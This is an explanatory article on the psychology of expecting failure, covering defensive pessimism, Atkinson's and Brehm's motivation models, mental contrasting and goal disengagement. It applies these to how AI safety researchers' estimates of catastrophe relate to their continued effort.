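# Defensive pessimism, learned helplessness and whether expecting failure sustains effort

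## What does it mean to expect failure?

Expecting failure means believing that an undertaking is more likely to fail than to succeed. A person can believe this without feeling low. Psychologists have long studied how such beliefs affect effort, mostly in students, patients and volunteers who face tests, puzzles or illness. The same question arises in AI safety, the field of research and policy that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some people in the field think it will probably fail, and for some of them failure includes human extinction. They use the informal term p(doom) for the probability that someone assigns to extinction or a comparable catastrophe caused by AI.

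On the ordinary view of motivation, people who expect to fail should see no point in working and so stop, or at least work less. People's advice reflects this view. In *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015) gave 80 people in the United States short stories about someone with a known chance of success, such as an investor in a new business whose true chance was 65%, and asked what that person ought to believe. Participants favoured an accurate belief when the investor had decisions to make, but an overly optimistic one when she needed motivation to work hard.

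Some anxious people prepare better by expecting the worst, a strategy called defensive pessimism. Norem and Cantor's *Defensive pessimism* (1986) describes experiments in which low expectations seemed to keep anxiety from becoming debilitating. According to Wellesley College's *Professor Julie Norem talks with the Globe and the Globe and Mail* (2013), Norem told a newspaper that anxious people do better with this strategy than when they try to be optimistic.

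Some AI safety workers also keep working despite long odds. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the problem for many years, has argued that humanity is very likely doomed and that his colleagues should aim to "die with dignity", meaning that they should do whatever most improves the odds of survival. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepted the grim odds for the sake of argument but found the slogan demotivating and depressing. (A card player's outs are the few cards that could still win the hand.) The two men could agree about the odds and still disagree about what keeps a person working. MIRI has not stopped. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, which ran into January 2026, it planned to attempt projects unlike any it had tried before.

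### Four beliefs

Part of the puzzle is that "expecting failure" can mean four different beliefs. A researcher may doubt that the whole endeavour will succeed. She may doubt that her actions affect its chances; the size of that effect is called its controllability. She may doubt that she can do her own task, which is low self-efficacy. Or she may be sure that she can do the task but doubt that doing it would help, which is a doubt about response efficacy.

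The most important distinction here comes from Bandura's *Self-efficacy* (1977), which separates efficacy expectations, or beliefs about whether one can perform a behaviour, from outcome expectations, or beliefs about what that behaviour will lead to. Someone may be convinced that regular exercise would help his heart but equally convinced that he could never keep it up, so more information about the benefits will not get him to exercise.

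People can give up for two different reasons. They may think they are incapable, or they may think they are capable but expect their efforts to have no effect. Bandura used this distinction to criticize the theory of learned helplessness, the passivity that follows bad events a person cannot control, because the theory dealt only with the second reason. A person who feels incapable needs skill and some experience of success, while a capable person in an unresponsive setting needs the setting to change and would not benefit from a course in self-confidence.

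Bandura also wrote that most studies of his day measured expectations by asking people how much they expected to benefit from a treatment. The answers mixed hope, wishful thinking and faith in the therapist, so it did not surprise him that they had little relation to how much people changed. He instead listed specific actions in order of difficulty, asked people which ones they could perform, and had them rate their certainty about each. His criticism still applies to studies that measure pessimism with a single question. Asking researchers for their p(doom) looks much more like the general question about treatment than like Bandura's list.

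Experimenters can vary these beliefs separately. In *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, Maddux and Rogers (1983) had 153 undergraduate smokers read invented educational essays. The essays differed in how probable and how serious they made smoking-related illness, how far quitting would reduce the risk, and how able the reader was to control the habit. Smokers reported stronger intentions to quit when illness seemed more probable, quitting seemed more effective, and they felt more able to quit. So making a bad outcome seem more probable strengthened the intention to act, though not necessarily action itself, while the ordinary view suggests the reverse. But the smokers were reading about the risk of illness if they kept smoking, whereas a researcher's p(doom) usually already accounts for everything she and her colleagues are going to do about the problem.

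### Two researchers

A small calculation shows how far the beliefs can come apart. Suppose that one researcher puts the field's chance of success at 90% and another puts it at 10%. Each gives her own project a 40% chance of working, and each thinks that a working project would add 0.1 percentage points to the field's chance. If a failed project adds nothing, then

expected gain from acting = chance that the project works × gain if it works = 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.04 percentage points.

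| Belief | Hopeful researcher | Gloomy researcher |
|---|---|---|
| The field succeeds without her project | 90% | 10% |
| Her project works (self-efficacy) | 40% | 40% |
| What a working project adds (response efficacy) | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| What her acting adds on average (controllability) | 0.04 points | 0.04 points |

The multiplication doesn't include the field's overall chance of success. If one researcher expects to raise that chance from 90% to 90.04%, another expects to raise it from 10% to 10.04%, and they care equally about the result, the more pessimistic one has no less reason to work.

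The example assumes that a project that works adds the same amount to the probability of success at both levels, which may not be true. Many people picture success as an S-shaped curve on which good work shifts the log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by a fixed amount. The gain in probability is then roughly proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the same work still adds the same amount for both researchers. It is 0.25 at 50%, where the work adds nearly three times as much, and about 0.01 at 1%, where it adds about a ninth of what it adds at 10%. In this model, extreme pessimism weakens the case for working, extreme optimism weakens it just as much, and a probability of exactly zero removes it entirely.

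Real people also don't always fit the table neatly. A researcher may be pessimistic about the field because she thinks its projects, including her own, do not help, so her low odds and low response efficacy go together. A survey that measures only p(doom) cannot distinguish her from an equally pessimistic colleague who thinks her own work is useful. The calculation also covers only the reasons people have to work, and people are not always moved by their reasons. The pessimistic researcher may accept the arithmetic and still find it hard to start work. Whether low odds reduce effort even when they leave the marginal gain unchanged is a psychological question that the calculation cannot answer.

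### Effort, persistence, performance and wellbeing

"Keeps working" is as vague as "expects to fail". Effort is how hard someone works, persistence is how long they continue, performance is how good the result is, and wellbeing is how the person fares meanwhile. An expectation can affect one of these without affecting the others.

Tenney and her colleagues tested how expectations affect effort and performance using *Where's Waldo?*, a series of children's puzzle books in which the reader hunts for one small figure in a crowded picture. They gave 310 people a short practice round and then told them, at random, either that they would probably beat 75% of test-takers or that they would probably land in the bottom 25%. Everyone then tried twelve pictures and could give up on any of them. The encouraged group searched for 15.0 minutes on average and the discouraged group for 12.4. The encouraged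 group found 5.57 Waldos and the discouraged group 5.29, a difference that chance could easily produce. Another 101 people who saw the materials and guessed the results expected a difference of about two Waldos. Tenney and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Bouffard-Bouchard (1990), who altered the feedback that 64 undergraduates received on a verbal task. Higher self-efficacy led the students to complete more problems but not to get more of them right.

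Minutes at a screen measure persistence but not effort, since a person can stare at a crowded beach for a long time without looking very hard. Persistence also may not be good for the person who persists. Tenney and colleagues cite research by Wrosch and others in which giving up on an unreachable goal was good for wellbeing. An AI safety researcher who never quits might be doing excellent work, doing poor work, or making herself ill, and her years in the field would be the same in each case.

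The Waldo result is hard to apply to such a researcher. The feedback was about the searcher's own skill, and in a solitary puzzle, doubting your skill means doubting your success, because the puzzle isn't part of any larger endeavour. Three or four of the beliefs are therefore tied together, and an experimenter who lowers one lowers the others. This sort of experiment doesn't put anyone in the position of a gloomy researcher who thinks highly of her own project.

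### Different people, or one person over time

Suppose a survey showed that researchers with a high p(doom) work longer hours than their colleagues. Pessimism might make people work more, but those who work longest may also read the most alarming papers, or the pessimists who lost heart may have left the field before the survey. The survey compares different people at one moment, whereas the question about motivation is usually how one person's hours change when her estimate of the odds gets worse.

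The two comparisons can give opposite answers. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, argue that a trend across a whole population can reverse inside its subgroups, and that this happens more often in psychology than researchers think. In a visual search task described in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, eleven people each completed four blocks of 288 trials, and whenever a given person sped up, that person's accuracy tended to fall. A comparison across people could easily show the reverse, since a sharp-eyed searcher can be both faster and more accurate than a tired one. *Association Between the Severity of Depressive Symptoms and Human-Smartphone Interactions*, a study of mood and phone use, found that people tended to report a greater loss of interest in things when they used fewer apps than was usual for them, but that people who habitually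 used fewer apps than others showed no such tendency.

Much of psychology tests ideas about change within a person by comparing different people. *Averting the Next Credibility Crisis in Psychological Science* treats this mismatch as systematic. Random assignment solves part of the problem. If a computer decides who hears good news and who hears bad, the two groups should differ in little else, so a gap between them is evidence that the news caused it. But the groups can still differ by chance. In one of Tenney's mathematics experiments, the *discouraged* group scored higher, 45% against 38%, apparently because it happened to contain slightly better mathematicians. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for scores on a practice test. The result is also an average over people who may react differently. In the Waldo experiment, people who were more optimistic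 in general responded more strongly to encouragement, though this finding was exploratory and needs to be replicated.

### Reading d and r

Psychologists report the size of an effect in two main ways. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) explains both. One is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their average. In the Waldo experiment, the encouraged group persisted 2.56 minutes longer on average and the standard deviation was a little over 8 minutes, so d was 0.31. The two groups overlapped heavily, and many discouraged people persisted longer than encouraged ones.

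The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and describes how well one quantity predicts another. For two groups of equal size, r = d/√(d² + 4), so the Waldo figure converts to an r of about 0.15. If all the searchers were split at the median search time, about 57 or 58 of every 100 encouraged people would fall in the longer-searching half, compared with about 42 or 43 of every 100 discouraged people.

The statistician Jacob Cohen's old convention was to call a correlation (r) of 0.10 small, 0.30 medium and 0.50 large. Funder and Ozer think these labels are meaningless without something to compare them with, and report that Cohen came to regret them. They prefer to compare correlations with familiar examples. Taking an antihistamine correlates with relief from a runny nose at about 0.11, taking ibuprofen with pain relief at about 0.14, and being male with weighing more at about 0.26. The average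 published effect in social psychology is about 0.21. On their own scale, 0.10 is small, 0.20 medium and 0.30 large, and they suspect that anything of 0.40 or more is a gross overestimate.

They also warn against squaring r to get a "percentage of variance explained". In a game where you toss a nickel and a dime and keep whichever coins land heads, the dime is worth twice as much as the nickel, and its correlation with your winnings is also exactly twice as high, 0.89 against 0.45. Squaring the correlations gives 80% and 20%, which makes the dime seem to matter four times as much.

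With 310 people, the margin of error around the effect size d is roughly 0.22 either way. The estimated effect on Waldo performance was d = 0.11, so the true effect could be slightly negative or as high as about 0.33, which is no smaller than the effect on persistence. That experiment alone does not prove that encouragement lengthened the search without improving it. The mathematics tests strengthen the case, with a d of 0.06 in one experiment and 0.02 in a repeat with Berkeley participants. But the first of these experiments allowed at most 90 seconds a problem, so extra persistence had little chance to improve scores.

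Published effect sizes also tend to be inflated, because journals favour striking results. *The meaningfulness of effect sizes* (2019) describes the inflation as dramatic, and adds that typical effects differ so much between branches of psychology that no single set of benchmarks fits them all. Researchers also disagree about how much a small effect matters. Funder and Ozer hold that an effect that barely shows on a single occasion can add up over many. Primbs et al. (2022) object to a related argument by Götz and others, which they think could justify calling any small effect important. Over a career of several decades, two and a half extra minutes at a puzzle would add up to a lot if the same push came every day, but to almost nothing if people got used to the good news by the end of the week.

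## How does effort change as success looks less likely?

Discouraged people gave up looking for Waldo sooner than encouraged ones, as the ordinary view of motivation would suggest. But according to some psychological theories, bad odds can leave effort unchanged or even increase it. One theory is that effort peaks when success and failure are equally likely. Another is that it rises as a task gets harder, then collapses once the person decides that success is impossible or would take too much effort.

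### Probability times value

Expectancy-value theory puts the ordinary view into a formula:

motivation = probability of success × value of success.

One way to model motivation is to multiply the value of success by a person's estimate of her chances. If success is worth 100 units to her, her motivation is 90 when she puts her chances at 90%, 50 at 50%, and 10 at 10%. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2019), in *Goal Attainment*, trace this approach to Edward Tolman, who in 1932 explained behaviour partly by purposes and expectations, and then to Leon Festinger and John Atkinson, who used it to study how people choose their goals.

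Under the formula, pessimists can still keep working. A large enough stake makes up for poor odds, since a goal worth 1,000 units at 10% scores 100, which is more than the first goal scored at 90%. Quitting also depends on the alternatives. Someone will stay with a task that scores 10 if everything else scores 5, so worse odds mainly make her more likely to switch when another option comes up.

The simple product also leaves out what would happen if she did nothing. A more careful version multiplies the value of success by how much acting changes the probability of success. Under this version, the hopeful and gloomy researchers in the earlier example have equal reason to work.

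### Atkinson's model

People take little pride in an easy win and a great deal in a hard one. Atkinson (1957), in *Motivational Determinants of Risk-Taking Behavior*, therefore made the value of success depend on the odds. If P is a person's own estimate of her chance of success, success is worth 1 − P to her. Failure has a value of −P, because failing at something easy is humiliating and failing at something very hard is not. Each person also has two fairly stable motives, a motive to succeed (Ms) and a motive to avoid failure (Mf). Multiplying motive, probability and value gives

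attraction of the task = Ms × P × (1 − P)

fear of the task = Mf × (1 − P) × (−P)

net tendency = (Ms − Mf) × P × (1 − P).

For someone with Ms = 3 and Mf = 1, the net tendency is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 when the chance of success is 10%, 0.50 when it is 50%, and 0.18 when it is 90%. She is most drawn to tasks with an even chance of success, and is equally drawn to those she is very likely to fail and those she is very likely to complete.

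| Chance of success | Probability × value (success worth 1) | Atkinson, Ms = 3, Mf = 1 | Atkinson, Ms = 1, Mf = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.18 |

The product P × (1 − P) also appeared in the log-odds model, where it measured how much good the work would do. In Atkinson's model it measures how much a person wants to do the work, and the curve would have the same shape even if the work did no good.

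When a person's motive to avoid failure is larger, every number in the last column is negative, and she would rather not attempt any of the tasks. If social pressure makes her pick one, she should avoid the task with an even chance of success, which frightens her most, and choose either a task so easy that she can't fail or one so hard that nobody could blame her for failing.

Atkinson separately considered the case where she has no choice of task. Suppose someone hands her a task and walking out would be worse than doing it. She can then avoid failure only by succeeding, so her fear and her ambition both push her to work. The two motives add up to (1 + 3) × P × (1 − P), which is 0.36 at a 10% chance of success, 1.00 at 50% and 0.36 at 90%. So the fearful person should try hardest when the chance is even, although she would be least likely to choose that task herself.

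The model also covers repeated failure. Suppose the ambitious person starts out 80% confident, so her tendency is 0.32. A failure that lowers her confidence to 70% raises her tendency to 0.42. Further failures keep raising it until she thinks her chances are even, and then they weaken it. If she had started at 30%, the first failure would have weakened it. Atkinson thought this was why ambitious people often persist after failing, since they tend to be confident at the start.

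If a fearful person fails at a nearly hopeless task she has chosen, as she probably will, she lowers her estimate of the odds and the task frightens her even less. With the motives in the last column, the figure rises from −0.18 at 10% to about −0.10 at 5%. Atkinson expected her to keep choosing the same task. A person could therefore persist at a lost cause because losing there hurts so little, and an observer might mistake her persistence for unusual courage.

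### How the model fared

Atkinson offered female college students a modest cash prize for doing well at two 20-minute tasks. He varied their chances by telling each student how many people she was competing against and how many prizes there were. Students with strong and weak achievement motives both performed better at intermediate odds than at the extremes, as the model predicts when people can't choose their task.

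Other early experiments tested which odds people choose. David McClelland had five-year-olds throw rings over a peg from any distance they liked. Those with a strong achievement motive more often threw from a moderate distance, while the others more often stood very close to the peg or so far away that they could hardly succeed. Atkinson and his colleagues found a similar preference in gambling, where skill makes no difference. They offered bets with equal expected winnings, such as a guaranteed 30 cents or a one-in-six chance of $1.80, and people with a strong achievement motive more often chose the intermediate odds.

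Atkinson's model predicted that effort would peak at an even chance of success. But in both his prize experiment and McClelland's ring toss, people with a strong achievement motive did the most, or chose most often, when their chance of success was about 33%. Atkinson responded by assuming that ambitious people overestimate their chances, so that a stated one-in-three chance feels like an even one. This is plausible, and he cited two earlier studies in which ambitious people did expect higher scores. But he added the assumption after seeing the results, and it makes the model harder to refute.

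Petrovsky (2022), in *Risk-Taking as Designed by Lefebvre*, reports that the same discrepancy persisted in later research, with success-oriented people preferring tasks they had a 30% to 40% chance of solving. Results for people who mainly fear failure were ambiguous. He concludes that the evidence did not clearly confirm the model, and proposes another with the same three variables and a preferred chance of success of about 38%. He arrived at his model by reinterpreting existing data, so it still needs to be tested separately.

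Measurement was also a problem. Atkinson scored the achievement motive from stories that people made up, and he inferred a strong fear of failure from a low score. He gave reasons, including a negative correlation between the score and test anxiety, but acknowledged that a low score was hardly a direct index of fear. Someone with a low score might be afraid of failing, or might not care about achievement.

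Atkinson's model is also about pride, and he meant it for situations in which people act only to achieve something or to avoid failing at it. He said that real life only approximates these situations. A parent looking for a treatment for a sick child doesn't value the child's recovery more because it is unlikely. For someone like that, the value of success stays roughly fixed as the odds get worse, so the part of Atkinson's argument that makes long shots attractive no longer applies.

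### Effort that rises and then collapses

Jack Brehm's motivational intensity theory assumes that people don't like to waste energy. They put in as much effort as a task needs, provided that success is possible and worth that effort. According to Stanek and Richter (2016), the theory predicts that effort will increase in proportion to difficulty up to a limit set by the importance of success, and that people will make no effort beyond that limit.

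Suppose a student thinks passing a course is worth at most six hours of revision. If passing takes two hours, she works for two, and if it takes five, she works for five. If it takes seven, she does none, because six hours wouldn't be enough to pass. Now suppose she needs the course to graduate, which raises her limit to twelve hours. She still works for only two hours if two are enough, but she now works for seven if passing takes seven. Greater importance therefore raises the point at which she gives up, but doesn't change how hard she works on tasks she would have done anyway.

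People often can't tell how much effort a task will take. Under the same theory, their effort then depends directly on how important the goal is. *Effect of Brain Stimulation on Effort Is Task Dependent* explains that they can't match their effort to what the task requires, but they can avoid putting in more effort than the goal is worth to them. The same applies when people can choose how difficult the task is.

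Brehm's theory relates effort to difficulty, which Atkinson equated with a low chance of success. But a task can have a low chance of success without being difficult. A lottery ticket and a very demanding exam might each offer a 10% chance, but effort helps only with the exam. Brehm's theory covers tasks where effort can bring success, so someone who expects to fail because the task is demanding may work harder than an optimist who thinks it is easy. If she expects to fail because nothing she could do would be enough, the theory predicts that she will stop trying.

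The two theories therefore disagree most about tasks that are hard but possible. As the chance of success drops from even to very small, effort falls in Atkinson's model but rises in Brehm's if success is important enough.

### Measuring effort at the heart

Researchers who test Brehm's theory usually measure effort through cardiovascular responses, because people's reports of how hard they tried are unreliable and their task scores reflect ability as well as effort. One of the best measures is the pre-ejection period, the time between the electrical signal that starts a heartbeat and the moment blood leaves the left ventricle. When someone prepares for action, the sympathetic nervous system makes the heart contract more forcefully, which shortens this period. Systolic blood pressure also tends to rise. Heart rate is a noisier measure because the parasympathetic system, which calms the body,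 also affects it.

More than 150 published studies have tested the theory in this way. Gendolla, Wright and Richter list the methods in *Advancing Issues in Motivation Intensity Research*. Experimenters varied how hard a task seemed by changing the performance standard or by comparing people who differed in ability, fatigue, mood or depressive symptoms. They varied how much effort seemed justified by offering money, having others evaluate the performance, or reminding people of their own death.

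Richter and others found the whole predicted pattern in an experiment reported in *Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on effort during a working-memory task*: effort rose with difficulty and dropped once the task became extremely difficult. Richter, Gendolla and Wright (2016) reviewed the field in *Three Decades of Research on Motivational Intensity Theory* and concluded that most of the research supported the theory's predictions but some findings did not fit. All three have spent years developing the theory, so an outsider might disagree about which findings fit.

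Muscle force provides a more direct check. Richter (2015), in *Goal pursuit and energy conservation*, had people squeeze a hand grip at four levels of difficulty. In one experiment each person did one level, and in the other each did all four. People squeezed harder when the task was harder, but they did not match their force to what the task required as exactly as they would have if they never wasted energy.

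*Clarity of task difficulty moderates the impact of the explicit achievement motive* (Richter, Mazeres and Brinkmann, 2021) reports two further grip experiments, which examined the achievement motive that Atkinson had emphasized. Whether a strong motive predicted a stronger squeeze depended on how clear the task's difficulty was. This fits Brehm's theory, in which ambition affects how much effort a person is willing to make, while a clear target lets her judge how much she needs to make.

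This may also help explain why Atkinson's students behaved differently from people squeezing a grip. Someone squeezing a grip to reach a set force can tell how much effort is enough, whereas a student competing for a prize can't, because she doesn't know how well her rivals will do. Many large projects are like the competition. For example, nobody knows how much work it would take to make advanced AI safe. If Brehm's theory extends that far, a researcher's effort should depend on how much she thinks is at stake until she becomes convinced that success is impossible.

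Mood is a separate influence on effort. Gendolla (2025), in *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort*, reviews 25 years of experiments and argues that feelings affect effort because people use them to judge how demanding a task is. If a low mood makes everything seem harder, it should increase effort on an easy task, where there is room for more, and make people give up sooner on a hard one. Two people who rate their chances equally low could therefore put in different amounts of effort if one of them is also miserable.

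These experiments mostly measure effort over a short period in a laboratory. A shorter pre-ejection period shows that someone is mobilizing energy now, but not whether she will come back tomorrow or do good work. The strongest evidence for the theory is therefore about how hard people try in the moment, while the question about people who expect to fail is mostly about whether they persist over years.

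### Does telling people to expect success help?

The theories above treat expectations as one factor among several. Tenney and colleagues changed expectations directly and asked other people to predict the results. In their Waldo and mathematics experiments, participants who were made more optimistic searched longer but scored little or no better. In the rest of the series, the researchers examined why people expect optimism to help more than it did.

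Tenney and colleagues found that people expected optimism to improve results when a person's actions had considerable influence over the outcome, and much less when they had little. If this belief were magical thinking, like the idea popularized by the self-help book *The Secret* that positive thoughts attract positive events, people would expect optimism to help even someone with no influence. So their belief is fairly sensible in form. They think optimism works through what a person does, but they overestimate how much it helps.

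Another possibility was that people overestimate how much a bit of good news changes someone's outlook. In one experiment, people took a practice test in guessing ages, received feedback designed to make them more or less optimistic, and then took a similar test. Observers expected the feedback to affect scores more than it did. The researchers then told a new group of observers how optimistic the test-takers actually were, so they didn't have to guess how well the feedback had worked, and asked them to predict the scores.

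The questions might also have drawn too much attention to optimism, because the observers heard about nothing else. In the last experiments, observers estimated people's scores from several cues at once. The Psychologist reported that they weighted the cues quite accurately except for optimism, whose effect they greatly overestimated. The magazine added that the work does not show optimism to be useless as a broad approach to life. This is fair, because persistence has little time to improve results in a single test.

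The Waldo result also doesn't show which theory is right. The discouraging feedback may have persuaded people that the puzzles were hard for them. In Brehm's theory, that could make them search more intently or give up earlier, but search times can show only whether they gave up earlier.

### How people think about a goal

Gabriele Oettingen's research suggests expectations affect commitment only when people think about their goals in a particular way. She distinguishes expectations (judgments about how likely something is) from fantasies (pleasant images of the future that people can enjoy whatever the odds). Oettingen (2012) argues that positive fantasies can reduce effort and success, even though positive expectations do not.

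In mental contrasting, a person first imagines the future she wants and then thinks about what stands in its way. This makes the obstacle look like something she has to change, which leads her to ask whether she can. She commits strongly if she thinks she can and lets the goal go if she doesn't. People who only fantasize about the future, or only brood on how bad things are, never reach that question. Oettingen expected them to commit moderately whatever their chances, and so to try too hard at hopeless goals and not hard enough at promising ones.

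Oettingen, Pak and Schnetter (2001), in *Self-Regulation of Goal Setting*, tested this with 136 female students in Berlin. Each student named her most important problem with another person, such as getting on better with her partner, and rated how likely it was to end well. She then listed good things about it ending well and obstacles to that. One group wrote at length about good things and obstacles in turn, starting with a good thing. A second group wrote only about good things, and a third only about obstacles. Each student then chose four of eight unfinished sentences to complete, and the researchers counted how many of her choices called for a plan.

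Among students who had contrasted, those with higher expectations made more plans (r = 0.44). In each of the other groups, the correlation was zero. The difference came mainly from the hopeful students, who planned more if they had contrasted. Contrasting did not significantly reduce planning among students with low expectations. So this experiment gives good evidence that contrasting makes hopeful people commit to a goal, but only weak evidence that it makes pessimistic people give one up.

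A second experiment with 95 first-year students came closer to showing the latter. The students thought about studying abroad in one of the same three ways, and two weeks later they answered a letter asking how disappointed they would be if they never went. Expectations and disappointment correlated at 0.46 among those who had contrasted and at about zero among the others. This time, contrasting students with low expectations anticipated less disappointment than those with low expectations in the other groups. But anticipated disappointment is a feeling, and someone can become less attached to a goal without working less toward it.

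Funder and Ozer recommend suspicion of correlations this large, and with about 45 students in a group, the margin of error around 0.44 runs from roughly 0.17 to 0.65. The researchers varied only how students thought and measured the expectations they already had, so a student who expected her problem to end well may have differed from a pessimistic one in other ways.

Some people use mental contrasting without being told to. In *Spontaneous Mental Contrasting and Selective Goal Pursuit*, Sevincer and Oettingen (2013) describe the strategy as leading people to pursue goals they expect to reach and give up others. Someone who keeps going against long odds may therefore have decided that the goal is worth it, or she may be a brooder who has never asked herself whether it is. In that case, an exercise meant to help her plan might lead her to quit.

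Energy for an unpromising task may also come from another goal. *Mental contrasting and energization transfer to low expectancy tasks* (2023) cites an earlier finding that people who were energized by mental contrasting about one wish also did better on an unrelated task. A person who is hopeful about one part of her life might bring some of that energy to work she expects will fail, though a carry-over within one laboratory session is weak evidence about years of work.

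### When quitting is good for people

Carsten Wrosch and his colleagues argued in 2003 that people with a goal they can't reach need to be able to disengage from it and take up new goals (summarized in Haase et al., 2021). People who find this easier tend to report better mental and physical health.

The largest review of this research, *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2025), combined 1,421 effect sizes from 235 studies. People who disengaged more readily had somewhat less stress (r = −0.25), anxiety (−0.21) and depression (−0.14). Across all measures of distress the correlation was −0.12, which is small on Funder and Ozer's scale. Disengagement had almost no relation to positive wellbeing, such as satisfaction with life (−0.03). Taking up new goals correlated with both greater positive wellbeing (0.26) and less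 distress (−0.21). In an earlier meta-analysis of 7,241 people, wellbeing was also less strongly correlated with letting go of goals (0.08) than with starting new ones (0.19). Quitting seems to relieve distress, but wellbeing seems to come from having something else to do.

Riddell and colleagues rated the evidence as low to moderate in quality. Most of the studies measured disengagement and distress at the same time, so the correlation may arise because calm people find it easier to give up goals. There were also signs that journals had favored striking results. When the reviewers kept only experiments and studies that followed people over time, the correlation stayed at −0.12, which makes it less likely that calmness explains the whole relationship.

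Most of the results on disengagement also come from a questionnaire, the Goal Adjustment Scale, which measures a person's general tendency to let go of goals. A high score doesn't show that someone has ever abandoned anything as large as a career. And the theory's advice is to let go of *unattainable* goals. A goal with only a 10% chance of success is still attainable, so a person who quits may be giving up something she could have had. According to Curtin University, Riddell thinks the next question for researchers is when to persist and when to change course.

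The review also found that disengagement was predicted by negative feedback about whether a goal suited the person (a correlation of 0.45, from only three results) and by an "action crisis", the state of being torn between carrying on and giving up (0.36, from seven results). Low mood did not reliably predict disengagement. Neither did feeling powerless or doubting that one's actions would matter, but that estimate comes from six results, and the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.33.

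People can also give up a goal only partly, by no longer caring about it but continuing to work on it, or by no longer working on it but still longing for it. According to Riddell and colleagues, Wrosch and others argue that both harm wellbeing.

Goals usually serve larger goals, and letting go of one can help with another. The reviewers report that in experiments that varied whether a goal was attainable, people often made more progress towards their overall aim when they dropped a smaller goal they could not reach. A safety researcher who abandons a method she no longer believes in may do so because she is still committed to the problem.

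## How does defensive pessimism work?

Norem (2008), in *Defensive Pessimism, Anxiety, and the Complexity of Evaluating Self-Regulation*, defines defensive pessimism as setting low expectations and then thinking through, in concrete and vivid detail, everything that might go wrong. Defensive pessimists keep working and usually do well, even though mental contrasting should make people with low expectations give up a goal once they have pictured the obstacles.

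She calls it a strategy rather than a trait because people use it for particular goals in particular situations. Norem and Cantor (1986), in *Anticipatory and Post Hoc Cushioning Strategies*, asked about a thousand students how they approached academic and social situations. Students' use of defensive pessimism in academic situations correlated only moderately with their use of it in social ones (r = 0.38), so a student who dreads exams may be relaxed about parties.

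### A talk, step by step

Suppose Maya has given ten talks, nine of which went well, and is anxious about another in two weeks. She wants very much to succeed and is just as afraid of failing. In Atkinson's model, these two motives cancel out, so she would have no net motivation to give the talk. Norem and Cantor see defensive pessimism as a way out of this paralysis.

Maya begins by predicting that the talk will go badly. This ignores her record, but it would make a failure less of a shock. Then she pictures the failure in detail. Her laptop won't connect to the projector. She forgets her opening, runs out of time before the main result, and can't answer a question about her statistics.

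She can do something about each of these mishaps. She prints her slides, learns her first three sentences by heart, times a rehearsal and cuts two slides, and gets a colleague to quiz her on the statistics. She is still nervous on the day, but she has spent two weeks on problems she could solve, and her talk goes about as well as that of a relaxed colleague who expected to do well and thought little about it.

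Norem gives the example of an anxious traveller who imagines the airline losing her suitcase and so carries a spare copy of her presentation. She connects this to research on goals, in which people succeeded more often when they broke a large goal into specific steps. Defensive pessimism differs from rumination, in which people go over the past repeatedly, and from catastrophizing, in which worry about one event spreads to a person's whole life. Maya's worries concern one future talk, and they are specific enough to act on.

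Someone as afraid of failing as a defensive pessimist might stay out late the night before a talk so that she could blame a bad performance on tiredness. Psychologists call this self-handicapping. Like defensive pessimism, it protects self-esteem, but it makes failure more likely. Norem and Cantor think defensive pessimists care too much about succeeding to take that risk.

Defensive pessimists also seem to stop worrying once the event is over. *Every Silver Lining Has a Cloud* (Zimmerman and LaDuke, 2017), a review and study of defensive pessimism among law students, describes research by Showers and Ruben (1990) that compared defensive pessimists with depressed people. The two groups had similarly negative expectations beforehand. Afterwards, the defensive pessimists became less anxious and thought about the event less, much as optimists did.

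### How the questionnaire finds defensive pessimists

Norem and Cantor gave 1,027 psychology students an early version of the Defensive Pessimism Questionnaire. Students rated nine statements about academic situations from 1 (not at all true of me) to 11 (very true of me). Four pessimistic statements described expecting the worst, imagining a very poor result, thinking about what to do if they got one, and feeling relieved after a success. Another four described having positive expectations, imagining a very good result, working out how likely it was, and feeling happy after a success.

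A student's score was her total for the optimistic statements minus her total for the pessimistic ones, so it could range from −40 to 40. The average score was 7. Norem and Cantor chose people from the two extremes for their experiment. The optimists averaged 25 and the defensive pessimists averaged −12.

The remaining statement was about having generally done well in the past. To qualify for either group, a student had to strongly agree with it and have a grade average of at least 3.0 out of 4. The groups' averages were close, at 3.34 for the optimists and 3.23 for the defensive pessimists.

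The definition requires past success because low expectations can be accurate. A student who has failed most of her exams and expects to fail the next one is making a reasonable forecast, and psychologists would call her a realistic pessimist. Maya's forecast is defensive because her past results don't justify it. Requiring past success also helps experimenters, because if the defensive pessimists were weaker students, nobody could tell whether a low score came from their strategy or their ability.

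But because of the rule, these studies are about people whose history contradicts their pessimism, and many of them know it. The questionnaire's first statement describes someone who expects the worst "even though I know I will probably do OK". Zimmerman and LaDuke also note that defensive pessimists think about bad outcomes without being convinced they will happen. A person who has weighed the evidence and puts her chance of success at 10% holds a different belief from Maya's.

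### Anagrams and false scores

*Anticipatory and Post Hoc Cushioning Strategies* tested 35 optimists and 34 defensive pessimists. They first predicted, on a scale from 1 (very poorly) to 11 (very well), how well they would do at solving anagrams compared with five groups, ranging from the general population to students with the same grades. They then had two minutes to solve as many as they could. The experimenter gave each of them a false score, randomly set about ten percentage points above or below an invented average. They made new predictions, did a second set, received the same kind of feedback again, and rated their satisfaction and how much control they felt they had.

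Before the first test, the optimists' predictions averaged 7.5 and the defensive pessimists' 6.7, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. The defensive pessimists' predictions were low for people with such good grades, but their average was still slightly above the scale's midpoint of 6, so they weren't predicting failure.

The two groups performed about equally well. The optimists averaged 40.1 on the first test and 36.5 on the second, while the defensive pessimists averaged 38.7 and 33.9. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant. But with about 35 people in each group, the margin of error around the standardized difference (d) is nearly 0.5 either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest disadvantage for the defensive pessimists.

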